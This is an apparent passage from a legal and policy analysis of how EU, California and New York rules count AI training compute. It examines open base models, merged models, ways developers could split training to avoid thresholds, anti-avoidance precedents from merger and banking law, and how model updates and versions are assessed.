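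Merged models are the hardest to trace, since they can have many parents, each with its own history. But when the parents share a base, the counting rule can matter far more than missing records. Suppose somebody merges ten fine-tuned versions of an open model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each fine-tune added 1% to that. If the base counts once, the total is 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would rise only to 6.5 × 10^24 if all ten additions were actually three times as large. If the base counts ten times, the total is about 5 × 10^25. Records matter more if the parents come from different bases, or if several of them went through long training that nobody documented.

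Exempting open bases wouldn't remove the need to check whether a model was built on one, either, but it would change which lie helps a dishonest company. If only a developer's own compute counts, a company that trained from scratch with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could claim to have started from an open model of 8 × 10^24 and report 4 × 10^24. If the base counts too, a company has a reason to hide that it used one. The false claim is easier to expose, because an auditor has only one base to compare with the new model, while finding a hidden base may require testing many.

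### Reports, defaults and audits

For each activity, such as pre-training or data curation, the itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose would describe the purpose, any open resources used, the calculation and the final figure, with reasons for every estimate and exemption. A report on the model that adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP to an open base of 8 × 10^24 might include these entries:

| Item | Evidence | FLOP |
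|---|---|---|
| Original pre-training | Published parameters and tokens | 8 × 10^24 |
| Original reinforcement learning | Undisclosed, assumed to be at most a fifth of pre-training | 0 to 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Modifier's own training | Chip logs | 4 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.36 × 10^25 |

The whole range is above 10^25, so on these assumptions nobody needs to find out how much reinforcement learning the original developer did. A single total would not show this. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed reports would be a burden and could expose sensitive information.

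The original developer could save everyone else work by publishing the training compute along with the weights. EU law doesn't require this, and it exempts qualifying open-source providers from even documenting the compute unless the model has systemic risk. The exemption therefore covers open base models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, which are the ones most likely to push a modified model over the threshold. To qualify, a developer must already publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Adding the compute, the number of training tokens and the name of any parent model would take little effort, though requiring developers to do so would probably take an amendment to the Act.

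Compute figures would still be missing for some older models and for models whose developers don't cooperate, so a rule needs default values. The EU's fallback figures for an unknown base help decide whether the modifier is responsible, but they don't supply a number to add to M. A regulator could calculate that number from the base model's public parameter count and a deliberately high assumption about training tokens. At 36 trillion tokens, the default would be 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a dense model with 7 billion parameters and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for one with 100 billion. A modifier could replace the default with a better-supported estimate. The default would be strict only for large undocumented bases, and it would give companies a reason to choose documented ones.

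An auditor can check a modifier's own compute against its chip logs, energy use or cloud billing records. Erben and colleagues point out that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU might have to rely on companies volunteering their cloud records. They suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold between a provider's two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That is too lenient for a threshold with a 30% margin, since one estimate could be 4 × 10^24 and the other 3 × 10^25 without being flagged. Honest estimates rarely differ by more than a factor of two, so a larger gap should at least prompt questions.

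The modifier's auditor can compare the weights to confirm which base model the modifier used, but can't inspect the original developer's logs. The regulator would have to ask that developer for the compute figure, but only once for each base model, and could then publish it for everyone who builds on that model.

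## How could one development effort be split, and what stops it?

Splitting means dividing one development effort between releases or companies so that no part crosses a threshold. How easily a developer can do this depends mostly on the counting rule. Under a full count, a developer gains nothing by publishing a half-finished model and then resuming from it. Under an own-compute count, each publication resets the total, so a regulator that exempts open models needs another rule to stop developers from exempting their own work by publishing it.

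A firm facing a threshold, T, of 10^25 FLOP could train a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, publish the weights, and then resume training from them with another 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Rule | Compute counted for the second model | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Full count | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Own-compute count, applied literally | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Own-compute count with a six-month exception, work resumes after three months | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
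| The same, work resumes after seven months | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| EU guidelines | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

Applied literally, the own-compute count does not limit the final total. A developer can use C operations without exceeding the threshold T in any one stage by splitting the work into at least C/T stages. If T is 10^25 FLOP, three stages are enough for 3 × 10^25 FLOP and ten are enough for 10^26.

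A firm that publishes the base also gives it to competitors. At Pistillo and Villalobos's rough price for compute, the firm would be giving away about $6 million of training. A company that sells access to closed models might prefer to accept the legal duties. The reset is most useful to open-weight developers, who publish all their models anyway and so give up nothing extra.

### What happens after seven months?

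Casper and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest that regulators may want to keep counting anything the developer itself released in, for example, the six months before development of the new model begins. Under that rule, a base model released on 1 January would count if development of the next model began on 1 April but not if it began on 1 August, even though the finished model could be identical.

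Waiting sets a leading laboratory back. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training compute grows four- or fivefold a year, so it roughly doubles every six months. If a firm paused for seven months, its rivals' training runs would have roughly doubled in size by the time it resumed. The delay matters less to a company that is already some way behind or can use its chips for other models in the meantime. Such a company could train in three two-month stages of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, with six months between stages. It would reach 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in about eighteen months instead of six, without ever having to count more than 9 × 10^24.

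The start date is also hard to determine. Casper and colleagues define development as curating data, training models, building the software around them and testing, and they exclude human labour and buying hardware. Engineers could therefore spend seven months planning the second stage, and the company could buy the chips for it, before development officially began. Preparing data would count as the start, but a large developer prepares data all the time, and only its own records show which model a batch was for. In practice, the developer would propose the date in its itemised report, and an auditor would have to find evidence against it.

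A regulator could make this harder to manipulate by dating development from the earliest work that went into the new model after the base was finished. If the firm trained the model on data it prepared in March, development had begun by March, even if the project plan lists a later start date.

The firm could instead start work on the second model before it publishes the first. The release then wouldn't fall in the six months before development began, so the exception as worded wouldn't cover it. The exemption covers only "pre-existing" resources, so it probably shouldn't apply to a base released partway through the project, but a legal text would need to say so explicitly.

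It would be simpler to drop the time limit and always count a developer's own earlier compute. Incomplete records are one of the reasons for exempting open models, but they don't justify an exemption here because the developer has its own logs. The change would have little effect on honest developers, since old base models used little compute by current standards. If the compute in a company's training runs grows fourfold a year, a base model from three years ago adds less than 2% to the total.

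But a permanent exception would leave the publisher worse off than everyone else. A rival could download the firm's base, add 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training and count only that, while the firm would have to count 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the same model. The full count avoids this because the same rule applies to both companies.

### Companies that work together

Two firms could get around an exception for their own releases if each published a base model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and then built on the other's, with each firm counting 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

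Casper and colleagues try to prevent this kind of arrangement by treating legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. They say this would stop companies from splitting development through open checkpoints "so long as they had a formal agreement to do so". But the two firms don't need a formal agreement, because each can follow the other's public release schedule. Even an informal conversation between their chief executives wouldn't make them formal partners.

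US merger law has dealt with a similar problem. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires the parties to many large mergers to notify the competition authorities and wait before closing. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) counts both what a buyer will hold directly and what it will hold through agents or "other entities acting on behalf of such person".

HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) describes how investors in the 1980s split share purchases to stay under the filing threshold, then $15 million. An investor would buy some of a company's shares and have an investment bank buy more. Under a separate agreement, the investor could later buy the shares the bank held, or the bank could require the investor to buy them. Neither purchase crossed the threshold alone. The authorities argued that the bank was acting as the investor's agent,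 and obtained settlements.

When counting compute, a regulator could check who paid for the second company's chips, who had rights to the finished model, and whether the second company received weights, data or technical help before the public did. The answers would help distinguish a disguised partner from a stranger who downloaded the model. Knowing that somebody will build on a release can't be enough, since every publisher of an open model expects that.

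A team can also move from one company to another. In December 2025, the chip company Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of another chip company, Groq, and hired many of Groq's key staff, including its chief executive. Neither a non-exclusive licence nor hiring requires an HSR filing. Two senators suggested that Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid review, but HSF Kramer argues that a deal with real economic substance isn't unlawful avoidance unless there is some sign of subterfuge.

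An AI laboratory could split a development effort by publishing a base model and letting another company hire the people who made it. They could then continue the same work from the same weights. If the rule counted only a company's own compute, the new employer's count would start at zero. A full count would include the compute used to train the base model, and no one would have to decide whether the move was genuine.

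### The EU's lifecycle rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has somebody else do on its behalf, counts as work on the same model, whether it happens before or after release. The guidelines have no six-month limit, so the firm in the example gets no benefit from waiting seven months.

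Splitting the effort may not even let the firm delay notifying the Commission. If the firm has already planned the second stage when it starts the first, it can foresee crossing 10^25 FLOP and may have to notify before it publishes the base model.

The firm's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP whether its second stage continues the same model or creates a new one, because the guidelines also count the compute behind reused weights. The firm could argue that the second stage is a new large pre-training run and therefore creates a new model. The Commission describes such a run as the foundational one that builds a model's general capabilities from a large amount of data, and 6 × 10^24 FLOP of broad further training might fit that description.

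A corporate group has a better chance of avoiding responsibility by splitting the training if the added part is small enough. Suppose a company publishes a base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a sister company owned by the same parent adds 2.9 × 10^24, for a total of 1.19 × 10^25. If the first company had done all the training, it would be responsible for a model over the threshold. But if the sister company counts as a separate modifier, it has added only 32% of the base model's compute, just under the third that normally makes a modifier responsible.

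The Commission defines a downstream modifier as someone distinct from the original provider who isn't acting on its behalf. Its passage on modifiers doesn't mention corporate groups, but says that control over the weights may be an important factor. Elsewhere, the Commission treats a company as the provider if it has a model developed for it and markets the model itself. To safely use a sister company as the modifier, a group would need to give it real independence and probably a separate brand. Few companies would reorganise that much for an extra 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the Commission could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that treats companies under common control as one provider.

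Developers could also split the work in parallel. Four companies each take the same open base of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and add 1.9 × 10^24. Each model's total is 9.9 × 10^24, and each company has added only 24% of the base's compute, so none of them is normally responsible for a model over the threshold. A fifth company then averages the four sets of weights, which takes almost no compute. Counting the shared base once:

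8 × 10^24 + 4 × (1.9 × 10^24) = 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP

The merged model is over the threshold, but it is unclear whether the fifth company is responsible for it. If the company modified one of the four models by adding the other three, the modification might include those three models' 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 58% of the first model's total. If only the averaging counts, the modification's compute is close to zero. The guidelines don't specify which figure to use for the one-third test. Under an own-compute count, the merged model's total would also be close to zero, provided that all four companies had published their weights and the fifth had no formal tie to them.

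Merging is an inefficient way to build a strong model, but it avoids any waiting period because the four companies can all train at once.

### Do California's affiliates share compute?

SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Among the definitions that determine who has duties, the text reproduced by Counsel Stack mentions affiliates only in the $500 million revenue test for a "large frontier developer". The definition of a frontier developer refers only to compute that "the person" has used or intends to use.

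The difference matters if a group divides the work. At ten times the scale of the earlier example, a parent company could train and publish a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and its subsidiary could train it further with another 6 × 10^25. The finished model would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations and would probably be a frontier model. But the own-use reading counts only the compute that each company ran itself, so neither company would be a frontier developer. The revenue test then wouldn't apply, however much the group earns, because only a frontier developer can be a large frontier developer.

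A single company couldn't avoid the law this way, even by waiting between the stages, and the group couldn't either if the law counts inherited compute. A court might also decide that a parent directing both runs has "used" the compute for both. But the legislature included "together with its affiliates" in the revenue test and not in the compute test, which weakens that argument.

The legislature could close the gap by adding the same words to the compute test. New York could do the same, since its amended law also combines affiliates' revenues, according to Cooley. Neither change would cover two independent companies with an informal understanding, because affiliation depends on control.

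### Consortia and shared data centres

A consortium may have no controlling member. When different organisations develop a model for a consortium that then releases it, the European Commission normally treats the coordinator as the provider, although the consortium itself may be the provider. If five members each contribute 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to one model, that provider is responsible for the total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule is less useful if there is no coordinator and each member publishes its own stage under its own name, because the members then look like a chain of unrelated modifiers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed standards would also have to cover crowdsourced and federated training.

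Under California's law, five consortium members that each used 2.4 × 10^25 operations would together produce a frontier model, though none of them would have used 10^26 operations alone. The consortium itself might count as the "person" that trained the model. If it doesn't, the law may again have no frontier developer to regulate.

HSR rules treat a joint venture as part of both parents if each owns half, but companies have avoided this by adding a third owner. In 1987, the construction company Beazer bought shares in Koppers, a chemical and construction company, for $14.8 million, just below the $15 million threshold. It also formed a partnership with two financial institutions, and the partnership bought more shares. No partner owned half, so the partnership had no parent under the rules and didn't file. Beazer later bought out the institutions under terms they had agreed in advance. The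 authorities sued, and Beazer agreed to pay $760,000.

This is a reason to count compute by model rather than by owner. Whoever releases the finished model would be responsible for the total, however many organisations supplied chips.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that a developer could also divide one training run among several data centres so that the share at each falls below a reporting threshold for cloud customers. The newsletter presents this as a possibility that would depend on progress in training across sites, which is difficult. Splitting the run wouldn't change the model's total compute, but a regulator that relied on each data centre's reports might not see that total.

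US banking rules show one way to handle splitting. eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution for cash reporting. Similarly, a cloud company could add up a customer's use across all its data centres. If the customer used several cloud companies, somebody would have to combine their reports.

### Would a spending threshold help?

Counting money instead of operations doesn't by itself stop developers from splitting a development effort. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's original spending test applied only to developers that had trained at least one frontier model. A developer that kept every model outside that definition would have escaped the test, however much it spent in total.

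How a law combines cost and compute thresholds also affects how easily a developer can avoid it by splitting a project. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model trained from scratch only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that requiring both narrows coverage. A developer could have avoided the law by splitting the project to keep just one total under its threshold. Casper and colleagues want either threshold to be enough, so that a developer would have to stay under both.

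A spending test could catch the firm that waits seven months if it counted everything a corporate group spent on the same line of models, with no time limit. At $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, the two stages would together cost $12 million, above a $10 million threshold. But the regulator would still need to decide which spending belonged to the same line, and falling chip prices would gradually let developers train larger models without reaching the threshold.

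### Rules that add things up automatically

Some laws against splitting combine transactions regardless of why they were separate. HSR rules do this when a buyer repeatedly buys assets from the same seller, as LegalFix's *Section 801.13* shows. If the buyer signs a letter of intent or agreement in principle, the rules look back 180 days for earlier ones with the same seller. This is nearly the same period as Casper and colleagues' six months, but it starts from a document that both parties have signed and dated, and no such document marks "when development begins". A compute rule could create one by requiring developers to register a project when they reserve chips or approve a budget.

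A company can also wait out any fixed window. In a submission to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which administers the HSR rules, one party argued that assets it would acquire a year or more after an earlier deal fell outside the 180-day window. That was a sensible argument from the text, and a developer that waited seven months could make a similar one.

The period for cash is much shorter. US banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in one business day, and they count several transactions as one if they know the same person is behind them. A one-day period would be useless for training compute because a single stage can take months.

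The EU's lifecycle rule also aggregates compute automatically, but with no time limit. A full count does the same, combining all the compute behind a set of weights, whoever used it. Both rules depend on reliable evidence of which weights a developer started from, rather than on a time limit.

EU courts have reached a similar position in environmental law. Certain projects must undergo an environmental assessment, often only if they exceed a size threshold. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Irish thresholds, including for peat extraction, that were based only on the size of each project and so let several smaller projects escape assessment. In a 2008 case about work on Madrid's ring road, it held that authorities couldn't avoid the law by dividing a project and ignoring the cumulative effect. Neither principle requires proof that anyone intended to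 evade the rules.

Location helps to show which road or bog projects belong together, and shared weights could do the same for AI models. A court that applied this reasoning to compute would ask about the combined effect of all the training behind the finished model, which comes close to a full count. Models from the same company wouldn't necessarily belong together, since a developer may train two models from separate random starting points.

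### Rules that ask about purpose

US law also punishes people who divide cash transactions to avoid bank reports, a crime known as structuring. The offence, set out in govinfo's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies only to acts done "for the purpose of evading" the requirements. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from the US bank regulators, says the transactions needn't exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any single day. A person can commit the offence alone, with others or on someone else's behalf, and no formal agreement is required.

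FFIEC gives a similar example of a doubtful case, in which a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank should look at the customer's history and the nature of the transactions rather than assume that this is structuring.

The same caution should apply to two releases of 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The innocent explanation is more likely for AI models, because companies routinely publish a model when it is ready and then improve it. A purpose test would need evidence such as internal plans, budgets or messages that discuss the threshold. The training might also provide clues, because developers usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of a run, and a base model published before that stage may be unfinished. Even this wouldn't prove evasion, since some developers publish intermediate checkpoints for research.

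A purpose test therefore works best for penalizing flagrant cases, where somebody has written the plan down. It is a poor way to decide whether a model needs safety testing, because the developer's intent doesn't affect what the model can do and might be established only after an investigation.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, has a purpose test for dividing services but also lets the European Commission act without applying it. Article 13, as quoted in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, bars platform companies from dividing their services "through contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to get around the Act's quantitative thresholds. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the Commission can still designate a company that divides its services as a "gatekeeper", the status that brings the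 Act's duties. It can also demand information as soon as it suspects a company of dividing its services in this way.

A similar clause for AI would say that dividing training between companies, releases or techniques doesn't prevent a model from being treated as a systemic-risk model. The Commission already has some of the necessary powers, since it can demand information from providers and designate models below 10^25 FLOP, but the AI Act doesn't explicitly ban splitting. The Digital Markets Act applies to an "undertaking", which includes a whole corporate group, while the AI Act defines a provider as a person or body. Copying Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act without that broader unit wouldn't solve the problem of training split between sister companies.

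### Clauses that look at the substance

The HSR rules also have a general clause against avoidance. Under Rule 801.90, *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), the authorities disregard any transaction or device that a party uses to avoid the Act, and apply the Act to the substance of what happened.

The rule's best-known recent case involved Canon's purchase of a medical business from Toshiba in 2016. Toshiba needed to record the sale before its financial year ended, which left no time for review. It sold all the voting shares for $900 to a company created for the deal, and Canon paid about $6 billion for a single non-voting share and options to take control later. Formally, neither purchase required a filing. The authorities argued that Canon had really bought the business in March, months before it filed, because the newly created company bore none of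 the risk. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million in penalties, together less than 0.1% of the price.

In explaining the case, FTC staff summarized the test as whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba's need for money was legitimate, but the structure met that need only by delaying review. The rule wouldn't have applied if the motive had been an unrelated benefit, such as a tax saving, and the delay had been incidental.

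When the firm publishes its half-finished base, a regulator would ask what it gained by publishing then. Users, outside testing and attention are benefits unrelated to the threshold. If the only apparent gain was a lower compute count, the regulator could disregard the publication and count both stages. Most open-weight companies could point to some genuine benefit, so the clause would mainly catch crude cases, such as a release that the company hid on an obscure website and never announced.

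The FTC's staff also explain that it is lawful to avoid review by buying shares worth slightly less than the filing threshold, because the purchase really is that small. By the same logic, a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP isn't splitting its training unless the developer, or somebody working with it, continues training from the same weights.

A clause against splitting needs to be clear about what the rule is meant to measure. Under a full count, that is the total compute behind the finished model, so the clause would do little except settle who is responsible when related companies divide the work. Under an own-compute count, the law excludes the compute behind open weights, so the regulator would have to explain why it should count for these particular weights. The regulator would need a definition of "one development effort" that covered common plans, funding and control.

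HSF Kramer concludes that no clear line separates lawful structuring from avoidance and describes enforcement of Rule 801.90 as sporadic. The same uncertainty would probably be costly for AI companies, but a regulator could reduce it by publishing examples and answering questions in advance.

| Type of rule | Existing example | What it would need for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic aggregation | Asset purchases within 180 days, or cash in one business day | A reliable record of starting weights, and a dated start if there is a time limit |
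| Purpose test | The structuring offence | Evidence that the developer divided the work because of the threshold |
| General clause based on substance | HSR Rule 801.90 | A definition of one development effort |
| Ban on splitting, with designation still possible | Digital Markets Act, Article 13 | A regulated unit that includes corporate groups, and powers to demand information |

These types work better together. A general clause may still cover a developer that waits out a fixed period, and automatic aggregation means the regulator doesn't have to prove intent in every ordinary case.

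### Has any AI developer done this?

There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer splitting a project to stay under a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe what they call a potential loophole, in which a developer could build up a model that was below the threshold instead of training a larger one from scratch. Casper and colleagues likewise discuss what developers could do.

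Publishing a model and later resuming its training isn't by itself evidence that a developer split the work to avoid a compute threshold. Moonshot AI published Kimi K2 and later resumed its training to make K2.5, but the two long runs together used only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so Moonshot didn't need to divide them to stay under the EU's threshold.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that splitting won't happen. The Commission's enforcement powers date from August 2026, and its guidelines already count reused weights, so developers under EU rules have little to gain from restarting the count. California's law has applied only since January 2026, and its threshold is high enough that few companies have had a reason to split their training. An own-compute count would give them a much stronger reason, and outsiders would rarely see the internal plans they would need to tell splitting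 from an ordinary release.

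## How are updates and successive versions treated?

Companies usually release AI models in stages for reasons other than avoiding a threshold. A company might publish a preview, then a first full version, and then train that version further every few months as new data and feedback come in. Each round of training adds compute, so a model that was under a threshold at release can cross it later.

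Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider keeps counting training compute toward the model's total after release, and the duties for systemic risk start when the total passes 10^25 FLOP. Not every update after that needs a complete new assessment. California also counts later training, but it requires a new report only when a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one.

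### A model that crosses the threshold after release

Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it in January. It then trains the same model with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP for an update in May, and 2 × 10^24 more for an update in October.

| Date | Event | Total compute | What the EU expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | First version released | 7 × 10^24 | No notification, but continued monitoring |
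| May | First update released | 9 × 10^24 | The same |
| 1 August | Company sets the budget for the October update | 9 × 10^24, with 1.1 × 10^25 expected | Notification by 15 August |
| Mid-September | Training passes the threshold | 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties begin |
| October | Second update released | 1.1 × 10^25 | Risks already assessed |

The European Commission expects a provider whose first estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring its actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. The company has two weeks to notify the Commission once it can foresee crossing the threshold, which here is when it sets the budget for the October update. Hoping to improve the model someday probably wouldn't count as foreseeing it. But if the company had reserved chips for both updates before the original training run, it should have notified the Commission then.

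The duties themselves begin when the model's total passes 10^25 FLOP, halfway through training the October update. The May version is already on the market by then. Since the Commission treats all of the company's versions as one model, the May version arguably becomes part of a systemic-risk model too, although it took only 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A light check of the May version should usually be enough, because the October version is presumably more capable.

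If the company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the company. The duties then apply from the date the model crossed the threshold, not from the date of the Commission's decision.

The company could try to rebut the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities, and at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP it might have a reasonable case. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. A model that crosses the threshold only after two updates may be well behind the leading models by then.

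Making this argument doesn't suspend the duties. If the Commission accepts the argument, the company must notify again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. A third update that greatly improved the model would probably reopen the question.

### Does the count stop at deployment?

Recital 111 of the AI Act describes cumulative compute as including activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". If deployment means the first release, the total in the example stays at 7 × 10^24 FLOP and the model never crosses the threshold. A company could release a weak preview after 10^24 FLOP, train it with another 10^26, and still have a counted total of 10^24.

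The Commission quotes the recital, but then asks providers to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". It also tells them to keep monitoring after release, so the total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the May update and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the October one. The guidelines don't explain how this fits with the recital's words "prior to deployment".

The two are easiest to reconcile if "deployment" refers to the version in question. On that reading, all the training for the October update counts, because the company did it before deploying that update. The recital also states only what the total "includes", and Article 51(2), which sets the threshold, has no cut-off date. The phrase may be meant only to exclude the compute used to run a finished model for users.

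A provider that wanted to stop the count in January would also have to argue that the October update is the same model as the January version. If the update were a new model, the provider would not have deployed it before October, and the Commission's rule on reused weights would still add the earlier 9 × 10^24 FLOP to its count.

Training after release should count toward a model's compute total. The best argument for fixing the total at release is that a company would know its legal position that day, but this certainty doesn't justify exempting unlimited later training, and monitoring the total places little burden on a developer.

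Applying "deployment" to each version separately works less well for a model that keeps learning while people use it, since there may be no separate versions. The Commission's running total covers that case more easily.

A company can't postpone its duties by calling the January version a preview. Under the Act, a provider makes a model available by supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A public preview from an AI company would normally qualify, but a prototype that only the company's researchers use would not.

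### Older models and the 2027 deadline

Article 111 of the EU AI Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The European Commission says this covers such models "throughout their entire lifecycle", so an update released after August 2025 can apparently share the grace period of the model it improves.

Suppose the timeline in the table took place in 2025. Because the first version came out in January, the developer would have until August 2027, about 22 months after the October update, to bring that update into compliance, even though its total compute is over 10^25 FLOP. A competitor that trained a new model from scratch with the same compute and released it that October would have had to comply immediately, although the Commission couldn't impose fines until August 2026. Article 111 makes no exception for systemic-risk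 duties, so on its face it postpones those too.

An outside company that downloaded the January version and added the same 4 × 10^24 FLOP would normally become a provider in its own right, because it would have added 57% of the original compute. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025), a law firm's guide, concludes that the rules should then apply to the modified model without the grace period. The outside company could therefore face a deadline almost two years earlier than the original developer, even if they released practically identical models in the same month.

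Clifford Chance is more cautious about the original developer, saying the guidelines "lend weight to an argument" that updates keep the grace period unless the developer carries out a new large pre-training run. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) also warns that the rules for older models remain ambiguous.

The exception could matter a lot, because the Commission sets no minimum amount of compute for a large pre-training run. A few weeks of fine-tuning for customer service clearly doesn't qualify, but Moonshot AI's long second run between Kimi K2 and K2.5 looks much more like a large pre-training run.

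Earlier drafts treated original developers more strictly. Orrick notes that under the consultation draft, a developer's changes to its own model could create a new model. According to Clifford Chance, earlier working documents used the same one-third test for original developers as for outsiders. The company in the example would have met that test only if the Commission had added its two updates together, since separately they added 29% and 22% to the totals before them.

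The wording of Article 111 gives some support to the Commission's final approach. High-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, lose their exemption if their design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. The paragraph on general-purpose models has no such condition. The difference may be deliberate, since the exemption for most high-risk systems has no end date, while the one for models lasts only two years.

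EU legislators kept the 2027 date when they amended the Act in 2026, and Mayer Brown still cited it in July. The Commission's general FAQ repeats the date but doesn't cover updates. The AI Office could clarify their treatment in its own set of answers, which CADE summarises, without amending the guidelines.

Until August 2027, the rule gives companies a reason to keep updating an old model instead of starting a new one. The advantage is probably small for leading developers, who have strong reasons to train new models anyway.

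### Does every version need a new assessment?

When providers update a model below the systemic-risk threshold, they mostly have to revise documents. They must keep their technical documentation current unless an open-source exemption applies. According to Clifford Chance, if they train the model on additional data, they may also have to revise the public summary of its training data every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

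For models above the threshold, most of the practical detail comes from the EU's voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. European Parliament Research reports that as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested formal technical standards for these models and was pointing companies to the code instead.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) bases its assessment schedule mainly on changes in risk, not version numbers. A signatory runs light, often automated tests at points it chooses in advance, for example after a set amount of time or training compute. It carries out a full assessment before first putting a model on the market and sends the AI Office a "Model Report" explaining why the risks are acceptable.

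The signatory must update that report if something materially undermines the explanation. Further training might do so, as might new tools or letting the model reason for longer, even though these add no training compute. If the signatory made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the updated version. It doesn't have to repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are still valid.

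The schedule doesn't quite fit a model that crosses the threshold after release. In the example, the company put its model on the market in January, when it had no systemic-risk duties, so in October there is no earlier Model Report to update. Under a literal reading of the schedule, the deadline for the first full assessment had passed before the duty existed. The sensible solution is to treat the October update like a first release and finish the assessment before releasing it. The code supports this, since it calls for signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose.

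Signatories must also send an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They can skip this report if the model hasn't changed, they will release a more capable one within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

To count as similarly safe or safer, a model must meet three conditions:

- It raises no materially different ways for a serious harm to occur.
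- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- It has no other known differences, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

Meeting these conditions also removes the need for independent outside evaluators. This saves a company much work when it releases a smaller or cheaper version of a model it has already assessed. It helps less with ordinary updates, which companies usually release because they are better. The October update would probably fail the benchmark condition if its extra 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training had the intended effect.

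A company can normally compare a new model only with a reference model that has gone through a full assessment under the code. However, a model already on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference without that assessment, provided there is no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

Small permitted gains could also add up. A version that passes as similarly safe could apparently become the reference for the next version once the company has done and reported its own assessment. After ten such steps, the latest model might be much more capable than the last one tested by outsiders. Comparing every version with the last externally tested one would avoid this.

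### What is a "substantially modified" model in California?

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The developer must publish the report before or at the same time as the release, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

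If the company in the example used ten times as much compute, its versions would total 7 × 10^25, 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Only the October update would exceed California's threshold of 10^26. It would need a report as a new frontier model, not a modified one, because the May version wasn't a frontier model. SB 53 explicitly counts later training, so it doesn't have the EU's problem with "prior to deployment".

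Suppose the company releases a third update after another 2 × 10^24 operations, less than 2% of the total. Whether the company needs to file a new report depends on the meaning of "substantially", which appears to have no compute figure. A percentage of compute would be a poor test because a small amount of reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model.

A better test would be whether the update makes the last report materially wrong. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report includes the model's intended uses and the kinds of output it produces. An update that let a text model generate video would therefore make the old report wrong, while one that corrected its spelling would not. The developer should also compare each update with the last version it reported on. Otherwise, a series of minor updates could transform the model without a new report.

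### Reporting only the best variant

A developer may also release several variants of one model at about the same time, such as a fast one, a coding one and one that reasons at length. The Frontier Model Forum proposes that when several variants of the same foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer should have to report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. It argues that assessing every variant would be extremely expensive and reveal little more.

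Assessing only the best variant could save a developer a lot of time. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most kinds of risk evaluation. A developer that released one variant a month for six months would spend about 120 business days assessing each one separately, compared with 20 for assessing only the best.

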